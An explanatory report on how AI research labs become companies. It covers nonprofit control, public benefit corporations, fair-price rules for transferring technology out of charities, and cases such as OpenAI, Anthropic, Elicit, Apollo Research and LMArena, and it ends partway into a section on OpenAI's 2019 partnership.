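# Corporate Governance When AI Research Labs Become Companies

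## How a research lab becomes a company, and where control can sit

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, for what purpose, and who can replace them. Its history in artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual because several leading developers started as research groups with a public aim and later became large businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in 2021 as a company with a public mission, and its shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026. Google has owned DeepMind, a London laboratory, since 2014. In each case, someone had to decide who would appoint the directors and how far the original purpose would still bind them after outsiders invested.

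### The price of computing

Developers train large AI models on many thousands of specialized chips, and bigger training runs have mostly produced better models. The chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity cost far more than gifts or research grants usually cover. When OpenAI (2019) announced its first commercial subsidiary, it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and knew of no existing legal form that balanced raising such sums with serving its mission. That autumn, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. For comparison, Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) cited the $4.6 billion a year that the charity United Way said it raised.

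Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about half of its $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Five years earlier, the whole company had announced a funding round of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Although revenue now covers the computing bill, Anthropic still wants investors because of its spending commitments. Forlini reports that it has promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is about twelve years of revenue at the second-quarter pace, though some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years. The November share sale came to about $93.5 billion, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

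A charity cannot raise money by selling shares because it has none. STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a Stanford talk, treats a purely nonprofit OpenAI as preferable in principle but says it could not stay one because of the cost of data centers. Labs bring in outside investors to cover such costs, but founders have a good deal of legal freedom in choosing what those investors get in return.

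### The legal parts

A nonprofit is an organization with a stated purpose and no owners. It may charge for its work and own companies, but it must put any profits back into its purpose rather than distribute them to private people. A subsidiary is a company that another organization controls. The law treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent, so a nonprofit with no shares of its own can set up a subsidiary that sells shares to investors.

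Every corporation has a board of directors. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's affairs under the board's direction unless the statute or the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Shareholders do not run the business, as Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, notes, but they normally elect the directors. The directors set the strategy and hire and fire the chief executive, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. So anyone who wants to remove a chief executive must persuade a majority of the directors or replace directors until a majority agrees.

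Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, this includes a duty of loyalty, which forbids directors from using their position for themselves, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce both with restraint. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision made carefully and in good faith by a board without a conflicted majority, even if the decision proved unwise.

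Directors of an ordinary company serve the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity serve its charitable purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), the for-profit form that OpenAI and Anthropic now use, must balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Courts leave so much to directors' judgment under any of these duties that who picks the directors probably matters more than how the duty is worded.

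A Delaware charter may give one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and then only holders of that class vote on removing those directors without cause. At OpenAI, however, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but others can also remove them.

A more familiar device gives some shares extra votes. SpaceX, Elon Musk's space company, went public in June 2026 with one-vote shares for ordinary buyers and ten-vote shares for Musk and a few insiders. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) put Musk's economic stake in the company at about 42% and his share of the votes at more than 80%. They find that about 35% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had shares with unequal votes, up from about 10% in 2000. Critics expect founders with that much protection to entrench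 themselves at other investors' expense. The research that Adams and Ferreira survey is inconclusive on whether such shares lower a company's value, and in their own data, chief executives protected by unequal votes stay in office no longer than others.

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time and usually lists them on an exchange, where anyone can trade them. A US company first files a registration statement, typically on Form S-1. The main part of the statement, the prospectus, describes the business, the risks and the rights of each class of share. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, check the disclosure but don't judge whether the shares are a good buy, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*. After the IPO, the company must publish quarterly and annual accounts.

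A public listing need not give new shareholders control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered the public shares with one vote each, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, generally elects the majority of the board. A listing does let the public read the terms, buy shares, and sell them the same day if they dislike those terms. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI took a first step toward a listing with a confidential filing in June 2026, but had not decided on timing.

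### Who gets the money, and who can dismiss the chief executive

An ordinary share gives its owner cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the company's profits or sale price, and control rights, which are the power to elect directors and to approve or block major decisions. A hypothetical company shows how far a charter can separate the two.

A charity holds 25 of the company's 100 ordinary shares, and investors hold the other 75. These shares pay out equally but carry no vote for directors. The charity also holds one special share, which pays nothing and lets the charity appoint all seven directors.

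If a buyer pays $80 billion for the company, the charity receives $20 billion and the investors receive $60 billion. Any dividend splits the same way. But if the investors lose faith in the chief executive, they cannot remove her, even if they all agree. They own three quarters of the company, but none of their shares elects a director. The charity can remove her through the company's board. Four of the seven directors are enough to vote her out, and if the board refuses, the charity can replace the directors and let the new board vote.

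Next the company sells 100 new ordinary shares to investors to raise cash. The charity now has 25 shares out of 200, so its part of an $80 billion sale drops to $10 billion. It still appoints all seven directors, and would do so even if it sold all 25 shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points to this possibility at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's power over the board comes from a special share separate from its 26% stake. Bracy belongs to a coalition that wants the SEC to delay OpenAI's listing until the company explains such risks to investors.

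It is hard to say whether a mission is safer with a controller that has no money at stake. A charity that owns a quarter of the shares loses $250 million for every $1 billion of value the company gives up to be cautious, and it may come to care a great deal about that loss. A charity with no shares loses no money when the company is cautious, but it also loses none by governing badly, and the investors who would bear that loss have good reason to complain.

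There is a second difficulty, which no charter can remove. Suppose the invented company must raise $10 billion by the spring and only its present investors can supply it. They tell the charity that they will provide the money if the chief executive stays. The special share still carries the same power, but the company could now lose its funding if the charity uses it.

### Three routes from research to business

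*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) recounts that Musk, Altman and other founders pledged $1 billion in 2015 for research free of commercial pressure. Within four years, Altman was looking for more money. In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit created a company under its control, moved most of its staff there and let investors in, with a cap on their returns. A recapitalization in October 2025 converted those capped interests into ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group. When a lab becomes a company this way, the original research organization survives, with a stake it can sell and control it may need to defend.

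Anthropic's founders left an existing lab to start a new company. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, but no older institution had a right to appoint the new company's board. Any mission lock, a legal means of holding a company to a stated purpose when its owners or managers would prefer otherwise, therefore had to go into Anthropic's own documents. Its charter gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders thought safety and commercial success went together, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. That belief is a reason to do safety research in a commercial company, but it offers less guidance when the two aims conflict. A mission clause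 that only the founders could interpret would leave such decisions to them, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust gives other people a role.

DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google, which confirmed the purchase in January 2014 without naming a price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400 million to $500 million, while City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gives a higher figure, £400 million. The lab stayed in London, and City A.M. reported that it would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, under the oversight of Alan Eustace, a senior vice president. A sale like this largely solves the money problem, because the lab can draw on its parent's budget, but it also gives the buyer both cash-flow rights and control rights. To keep any independence after that, the lab needs a contract with the buyer or the buyer's goodwill.

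### What it means for an arrangement to hold up

In November 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit's board exercised its right to dismiss Altman. Within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and employees, he was back in his job and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Murray and Andhov conclude that the mechanism for keeping OpenAI to its charter was defeated.

An arrangement has held up if the holder of the power was able to use it, either did use it or credibly could have used it against the wishes of a strong party, and kept it afterwards. A strong party is anyone whose money, work or equipment the company cannot easily do without, such as a founder, a large investor, the staff as a group or a cloud supplier. The 2023 board was able to use its power and did so, but it did not keep that power, although the nonprofit as an institution kept its formal control of the business.

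Most arrangements have never been through a conflict like that. If the charity in the invented example and its investors are happy with the same chief executive for ten years, the special share should be classed as "never tested". "Tested and survived" is a much stronger finding, and it requires a conflict. The lawyers who drafted Anthropic's Trust called it "a kind of modest experiment", and any new device of this kind is untested at first, however well it is drafted.

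The phrase "credibly could have used" in the definition is hard to apply, because a power can work without anyone exercising it. Investors may drop a plan, for example, because they know the charity would refuse. Outsiders can't distinguish that charity from one that would have given way if asked, unless the conflict left some evidence, such as a plan that changed after an objection or a concession in a signed agreement. Without such evidence, it is safer to describe the power as "never tested."

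Musk sued OpenAI over its change of corporate form. In May 2026, a federal jury took less than two hours to find that he had brought his core claims too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission.

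## The separation deal: moving inventions, staff and money into a company

A company set up by a research lab starts out owning nothing. The lab owns the software and the trained models, and it employs the people who understand them. Contracts transfer some of the technology and staff to the company and set what the lab gets in return. Negotiating these contracts is usually a nonprofit lab's best chance to bargain, because once the company has the technology and the staff, its investors have little reason to offer the lab more.

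### What changes hands

Most of what moves is intellectual property, meaning legal rights over inventions, code, writing and names. A US employer normally owns the code its employees write as part of their jobs, so a nonprofit can usually sell what its own programmers wrote. Students, volunteers and contractors often keep their rights unless they sign them away. Data may come with terms that forbid passing it to a business. A trained model is a large file of numbers. It is unclear how far copyright covers such a file, so labs protect it mainly through secrecy and contracts. Names are trademarks, and users may know the product's name much better than the lab's.

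The lab can either assign these rights, which transfers ownership permanently, or license them, which lets the company use the technology while the lab keeps ownership. A license is sometimes exclusive, and the company often pays royalties, which are a share of sales. The lab can usually end the license if the company breaks its terms. Investors tend to dislike that risk and press for an assignment. One compromise is an assignment with a license back, under which the company owns the technology and the lab may keep using it for research.

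Founders can also transfer their work to the company without going through the lab. Luthien, a small AI safety nonprofit, began turning into a public benefit corporation in 2026 after it joined a start-up program that only takes for-profit companies. It calls the transfer of intellectual property "not applicable" because its founders assigned their work directly to the new company when they incorporated it. That leaves the nonprofit with nothing to sell, which is fair only if the founders owned the work until then. Luthien says it dealt with its donors case by case, but doesn't give the terms.

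A lab cannot sell its staff. They resign and the company hires them, normally without paying the lab. In AI, investors may be paying mostly for the team, so a lab can receive a fair price for its code and still end up with a small stake in the company.

### Why a charity must get a fair price

Federal tax law stops a charity from giving its technology to a company its founders own. In 1996 Congress created a tax on "excess benefit transactions", in which a charity gives an insider something worth more than what the charity gets in return. Until then, the only penalty the tax code specifically authorized was revoking the charity's tax exemption, which hurt the charity more than the insider.

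The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024) sets out who counts as an insider of a charity. The term covers anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, including directors and the chief executive. It also covers their families and any company in which insiders own more than 35% of the votes. A founder who runs the lab and will own half of the new company is therefore on both sides of the sale. If the company pays less than fair market value, the insider owes a tax of 25% of the shortfall, and a further tax if the insider doesn't correct the underpayment. Directors and officers who approved the deal knowing the price was too low owe 10% of the shortfall, up to $20,000 for each transaction. Separate rules apply to private foundations, which are charities that typically depend on one donor or family.

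The fair price is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither has to make the deal and both know the relevant facts. Nobody can observe that price for a one-off piece of software, so the IRS looks at how the charity set it. The IRS will presume the price was fair if directors without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on suitable evidence such as an independent appraisal or competing bids, and promptly recorded their reasons. It can then challenge the price only with evidence that outweighs theirs. A charity that skips these steps loses that protection but has not necessarily broken the law.

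A director with an interest in the company may answer the board's questions but must leave before the debate and the vote. Directors who work under the insider, or whose pay the insider approves, have a conflict too. A small lab whose directors are mostly its own managers may therefore have to recruit outside directors before it can sell anything to its founder.

A fair price may not be enough to protect a nonprofit's tax exemption, because a charity must also serve the public. The IRS's *Standards for Recognition of Tax-Exempt Status if Private Benefit Exists* (2008) gives the example of a charity that only teaches a program its president invented. The president's company licenses the program to the charity, sets the tuition and, when the license ends, takes any new course materials without paying for them. The charity does not qualify for exemption even if the royalties are reasonable,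 because all its work benefits the president and his company. An AI nonprofit could have the same problem after a fairly priced sale if the only research it still does is for the company.

### What $10 million of technology buys

Suppose an appraiser values a nonprofit's technology at $10 million, and the nonprofit contributes it to a new company in return for shares of equal value. Investors then put in $10 million in cash at a price that values the company, including their cash, at $50 million, so they get 20%. The company was worth $40 million before the investment, so the nonprofit's $10 million stake falls from 25% to 20%. Founders and staff hold the remaining 60%.

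Later the company sells new shares, and the buyers get 20% of the enlarged company. This dilution reduces every earlier holding to 80% of its former percentage, so the nonprofit's stake falls from 20% to 16% (0.20 × 0.80).

| Holder | Before investment | After the first round | After the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Founders and staff | 75% | 60% | 48% |
| First investors | – | 20% | 16% |
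| New investors | – | – | 20% |

Dilution by itself doesn't make the nonprofit poorer. If the new investors value the company at $200 million, a 16% stake is worth $32 million. If they value it at $50 million again, the stake is worth $8 million, less than the technology was worth at the start.

The founders' and staff's $30 million may reflect what investors will pay for the team and its plans, or the appraiser may have undervalued the technology. If the technology was worth $20 million, the nonprofit should have held 40% after the first round, and the company and its founders got $10 million too much. The tax on the insiders would be $2.5 million, while the directors who knowingly approved the deal would owe at most $20,000. A cautious board might wait for investors' offers before setting a price, since those are probably better evidence of value than an appraisal from a few months earlier.

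With a cash payment, the nonprofit would have avoided this uncertainty but given up any later gain. That gain can be very large. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's equity after the 2025 recapitalization at about $130 billion.

### Three nonprofit labs

Elicit, an AI tool that finds and summarizes research papers, began as a project of the nonprofit Ought. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there. The new company raised $9 million. Ought kept an equity stake, expected to do very little for several years, and said it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

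By Ought's account, three directors with no interest in Elicit approved the sale, with an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. Its tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, shows that Ought changed its rules in May 2023 to give the board the right to elect directors and to vote on a sale of substantially all its assets. Until then, only the chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had those rights. Without the change, Stuhlmüller, who went on to run Elicit, would have held the seller's vote while preparing to lead the buyer. One of the three directors joined the board that same month. The other two had been on it since at least early 2018, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, so they had served for years while Stuhlmüller could choose the directors. Still, the procedure closely follows the steps that the IRS rewards.

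Ought has not published the price or the size of its stake. Its balance sheet for February 2024 lists about $2 million in assets, nearly all cash, and no Elicit shares. The shares may be missing for accounting reasons, since Ought had called the sale financially prudent because of what the stake was worth. An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether the charity got a good deal. The announcements also don't list Elicit's directors.

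Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception, made a similar move in January 2026. It had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes in a project and handles its donations. Apollo Research (2026) says its new public benefit corporation hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, then paid that amount for it. The announcement doesn't give the price, mention any shares for the nonprofit side or say who approved the sale on that side. It names the investors in the company's first funding round but not the amount raised. It also says Apollo had warned its charitable funders since 2023 that it might make this change.

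Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" independent of the company and its funders, and will reserve a second if the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first seat. Mission directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations, but they would be a minority on a board of either size. Their job is to protect the company's purpose rather than the nonprofit's financial interest. The nonprofit's future was unsettled at the time of the announcement, although Apollo said the nonprofit's remaining money would go to work that fits its mission.

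The founders of FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, moved part of its team to a new for-profit company, Edison Scientific. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, the founders, Rodriques and White (2025), explained that drug companies wanted to use FutureHouse's tools, and that donated money should not pay for billing and customer support. They said they would run both organizations "for the time being", with strict controls on conflicts of interest. Edison Scientific has since raised $70 million and lists White as its chief technology officer.

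FutureHouse still does basic biology, mostly with money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its research fellows can use Edison's technology. It is therefore quite unlike the charity in the IRS example, whose only activity served its president's company. However, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) report in *Kosmos* that Edison took over the management of FutureHouse's public software platform. Both announcements leave out whether Edison bought or licensed the technology, what it paid, whether FutureHouse owns any of Edison, which directors approved the deal, and what the controls were. These details would show whether anyone bargained for the nonprofit, since the same two people run both organizations.

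### What universities get

Universities have made thousands of these deals. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts 2026* (2026) covers 776 UK companies formed since 2015 and counts only the shares that universities received for intellectual property and related support, not any they bought. The average stake was between 25% and 30% in 2015–2019. In 2025 the average was 16% and the median was 11%, though the data for that year are incomplete. These figures exclude spin-outs in which the university held no shares, roughly a third of the total. If the same proportion held in 2025, counting them as zero would lower that year's average to about 11%.

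University stakes in spin-outs vary widely, averaging 43% at Leeds and 13% at Cambridge since 2020. A government-commissioned review in 2023 recommended 10% or less for software companies, including most AI companies, because founders create most of the value after they leave the university. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that universities still took an average of 17% in software spin-outs in 2024 and 2025.

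The nonprofit in the worked example had 25% before outside investment, more than the average UK university gets. But the universities' percentages are probably too low a benchmark for a lab like Ought, because Ought gave up its main product and most of its staff, while a university that spins out a company gives up one project among many.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets US universities own inventions from federally funded research. They typically keep the patent and license it to the company for a mix of fees, royalties and shares. Start-ups and small companies receive 69% of university licenses, according to *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026) from AUTM, the association of technology-transfer professionals. *Impact of the Bayh Dole Act and Academic Technology Transfer* (2026), from the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns for the law, reports more than 1,050 new start-ups in 2025. Neither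 report gives an average equity stake to compare with the British figures.

LMArena shows how little may be public even when a large state university is involved. The site ranks AI models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. LMArena says it began as a project by a handful of graduate students and undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. In April 2025 they formed a company, which SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) names as Arena Intelligence Inc. A month later it raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's investments. The round valued the company at $600 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025).

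The University of California therefore owns part of LMArena, but as an investor that paid for its shares. The company's two 2025 announcements mention no license and no stake for Berkeley in return for the original work. Because students did much of that work, the university may have owned little of it. The company expects to earn money from the developers whose models it ranks, but the announcements don't describe any legal mechanism backing its promise to stay neutral. They also don't name its directors.

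In January 2026 LMArena raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion including the new money, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) by Cooley, the company's law firm. If all of that money bought new shares, the round diluted earlier holders by about 9%. If Berkeley had held 5% after the first round, its stake would have shrunk to about 4.6% but risen in value from $30 million to about $78 million.

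## A legal duty to a public mission: the public benefit corporation

Elicit, Apollo Research and Luthien chose the public benefit corporation (PBC) when they left the nonprofit form, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. The separation deal determines what such a company receives from the lab. After that, the PBC statute governs how directors may run the company, and it gives them wide discretion.

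### What the Delaware statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. Scientific, technological and economic benefits qualify. The statute doesn't create a regulator to judge whether a benefit is worthwhile or precise enough to be meaningful. It also bars a Delaware nonprofit corporation from merging into a PBC, so a nonprofit lab generally has to sell or contribute its technology instead.

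Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term good of humanity. This purpose includes developing AI, and a board could cite the same clause to justify either releasing a model or holding it back.

Delaware's PBC statute requires directors to balance the stated benefit with the interests of stockholders and of the people the company materially affects, but it doesn't rank the three. Chen and Mezzanotti's *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (2026) opens by quoting OpenAI's description of its new PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". The statute requires less, since the mission is only one of the three interests directors must balance. OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general are separate from the statute.

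### Two boards with the same model

Suppose a PBC has finished a model that would earn $3 billion in the next six months. Its safety team reports that the model gives real help to people who break into computer networks, and asks for six months to fix this. One board might agree to wait. Another, given the same report, might hear from customers who want to use the model to defend their networks, add some monitoring and release it.

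Stockholders would probably lose a lawsuit against either board. A PBC director meets the duty to stockholders and the company if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A court would not decide which board was right. The cautious directors can say openly that they gave up $3 billion to protect strangers, and the other directors can say that the revenue and the customers' security outweighed the risk.

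The directors who released the model could lose this protection if they had refused to read the safety report, or if one of them stood to profit personally from a customer's contract. Owning stock in the company does not normally count as a conflict. Even directors who did no balancing at all might owe no damages, because many charters excuse directors from damages for careless decisions. The statute lets that excuse cover a failure to balance if there was no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't say otherwise. The owners of the hacked networks would have to sue the directors under some other law, because the PBC statute gives people outside the company no claim.

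An ordinary corporation could often delay the model too. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, notes that even scholars who think Delaware boards must put stockholders first accept that boards have broad latitude to help other people. To be safe, a board only has to present its decision as good for stockholders in the long run. The cautious directors could have said that a hacking scandal would cost more than $3 billion. PBC status mainly lets directors give their real reason for a decision like this one.

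Public benefit status makes a bigger difference when someone wants to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, they would have had to sell, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. An ordinary board that has not decided to sell may have more freedom than this suggests. But once it decides to sell control, a Delaware rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case generally requires it to seek the best price reasonably available.

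### The first court decision

In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on whether that rule binds a PBC. The company, MPower Financing, lends money to international students. In January 2025 it needed cash because its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds, which already owned 25.5% of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert the debt into shares at $2.04 each, later raised to $2.25. Shares had sold for $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company.

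Holders of more than half the stock asked for a vote on the deal, and MPower's lawyer and chief executive had recommended one. A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal without a vote. The funds also got the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new shares, new debt and mergers.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the company sued the committee and the funds. Cook (2026), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* He held that PBC directors have no duty to pursue only the best price, since the statute requires them to balance other interests against it. He left open whether courts should still check that directors act reasonably when they sell control of a PBC.

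The stockholders lost because they could not overcome the statute's protection for directors. They conceded that the committee was independent and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They argued that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerns only one of the three interests. They later claimed that the committee had done no balancing at all, but Cook found that they had raised this too late and without supporting facts. He pointed out that they could have demanded the company's records before suing.

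The stockholders had sued over the dilution of their shares, not over MPower's mission, so the case doesn't show whether a court would enforce a mission against a reluctant board. It does show that the statute protected directors who handed control to lenders when cash was short, and a lab with a large computing bill could easily end up in the same position. The statute also protected the funds, because it deemed the directors to have met their duties, which left no breach for the funds to have assisted.

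WSGR, a law firm that represents Anthropic, concludes that informed and disinterested PBC boards with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) is more cautious. The court ruled before the parties gathered evidence, on a complaint in which the plaintiff made large concessions, and a higher court could still disagree. It also didn't consider what a controlling stockholder might owe the other stockholders.

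### Reports and lawsuits

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement sets out the objectives and standards the board has chosen, the facts about the company's progress under those standards, and an assessment of how well it did. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. At a listed company, anyone can become entitled to the statement by buying a share.

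Other states' laws have often required more, and companies have often ignored them. *An Early Report on Benefits Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than 10% of the early benefit corporations it studied, as the form is usually called outside Delaware, complied with the duty to report. That figure comes from the form's first years, and outsiders can't easily produce a current figure for Delaware because companies there may keep their statements private.

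Only stockholders can sue to make directors balance the three interests. At a private PBC, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At one listed on a national exchange, they must together own at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

This makes Anthropic's stock-market listing important for enforcement. Chen and Mezzanotti put the company's value in June 2026 at $965 billion, so a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. At the November offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million. OpenAI Group is still private, and 2% of its $840 billion valuation is about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but most employees presumably don't.

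An investor who worries about AI safety can therefore now afford to bring a case against Anthropic's directors, and so can one who thinks the directors are too cautious. The second group is probably larger. Either investor would still have to overcome the protection that defeated MPower's stockholders.

### How a company drops the status

Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the stock for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. According to Gibson Dunn, the state removed that requirement in 2020, along with a special right that let stockholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC ask a court to set a fair price for their shares. By default, either change now follows the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, in which the board proposes the amendment and a majority of the voting stock approves it.

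A company's charter can require a supermajority vote to drop PBC status, but few do. Dammann examined all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions. Only four had this requirement. Thirteen of the other 15 required a supermajority to change some other part of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause. None of the 19 made it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission. Nine had shares with unequal voting rights, which can protect a mission as long as the founders who hold the extra votes still believe in it.

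Dammann also found that PBCs were more likely to have protective clauses when their law firms had worked on earlier PBC listings. He argues that legislators should let companies experiment for longer before tightening the rules.

Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its public benefit status within about a year of its founding. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that it had incorporated in Nevada in 2023 with a duty to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law also required a yearly public report on that impact, assessed by an outsider. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report based on state records, dates the change to May 2024, before xAI's mergers with Musk's other companies. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting,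 xAI never published an impact report.

Hardly anyone noticed when xAI gave up its PBC status. A year later, in May 2025, Altman defended OpenAI's own plan to become a PBC by saying that labs such as Anthropic and xAI already used the form. That same month, Musk's lawyer described xAI as a PBC in court filings against OpenAI. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, eventually found the paperwork showing the change. Since xAI was private and needed only a filing to change its status, customers and the public had no obvious opportunity to object.

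### What investors make of it

Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs raised venture capital more often than other start-ups, although in theory investors should avoid a company whose directors may spend money on people other than shareholders. They used data on every PBC registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024. There were more than 6,000, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. Among start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, against 5.6% of other companies. The gap falls to 2.9 percentage points when the comparison controls for the year of founding and leaves out companies that changed their status later. It stays similar when the comparison excludes deals that involved investors with a formal social aim.

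The study doesn't show that becoming a PBC makes it easier to raise money. Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of the gap to investors' preferences. Venture firms were more likely to back PBCs after raising a fund with social goals, and investment in PBCs fell in states that stopped public pension funds from considering such goals. But investors don't seem to see PBC status as a threat. Among companies that both switched to PBC status and raised venture capital, nearly 80% switched after their first investment, when their investors could usually have vetoed the change.

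One explanation is that investors expect the duty to cost them very little. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2019) suggested in *The Future or Fancy?* that PBC status might be a secondary factor in venture investors' decisions. They also expected investment in PBCs to stay mostly in small, new firms for some time, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since attracted far larger investments than that forecast implied.

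Stock-market investors might be warier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some of them to discount the shares. A 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang, which Chen and Mezzanotti cite, offers some indirect support. It found weaker governance and lower investment at public companies in Nevada after the state gave managers more freedom to pursue other goals. Nobody can observe what Anthropic's shares would fetch if it were an ordinary corporation. A discount should also depend on whether buyers expect the company to give up profit for its mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Buyers who believed the prospectus would have little reason to pay less.

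### Permission to be cautious

Critics say the PBC form permits good behavior without requiring it. Dammann writes that the default rules "thoroughly undermine" a PBC's value as a commitment, since a company can change its charter or give in to investors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The critics are largely right about enforcement. The one major ruling so far protected the directors, and xAI gave up its PBC status without any public fight.

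Chen and Mezzanotti reply that a PBC should be compared with an ordinary corporation, where directors who put a social goal ahead of profit face more legal risk. A PBC removes much of that risk for directors who already want to be careful but does very little to constrain those who don't, so its value to a mission depends on who appoints the board.

In the invented company from earlier, a charity appoints all seven directors and investors own three quarters of the shares. Suppose a buyer offers $80 billion and plans to close the safety team. If the company is a PBC, the charity's directors can refuse because of that plan, and the investors, who would have received $60 billion, would find it hard to win in court. They could not remove the PBC status either, because the board would have to propose the change. If the investors appointed the directors instead, the board could accept the offer,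 and the same statute would probably protect that decision too, provided the board had first informed itself about the safety team's work.

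## A charity in control of a commercial subsidiary: OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

A charity appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, which is the main example of this arrangement in AI. From 2019 to 2025, the charity, the OpenAI nonprofit, managed the business itself and had a claim on all profits above a cap. Since the 2025 recapitalization, it has appointed the directors and held ordinary stock instead.

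### The 2019 partnership

In 2019, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In this legal form, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners supply money or work for a share of the proceeds and have little say in running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

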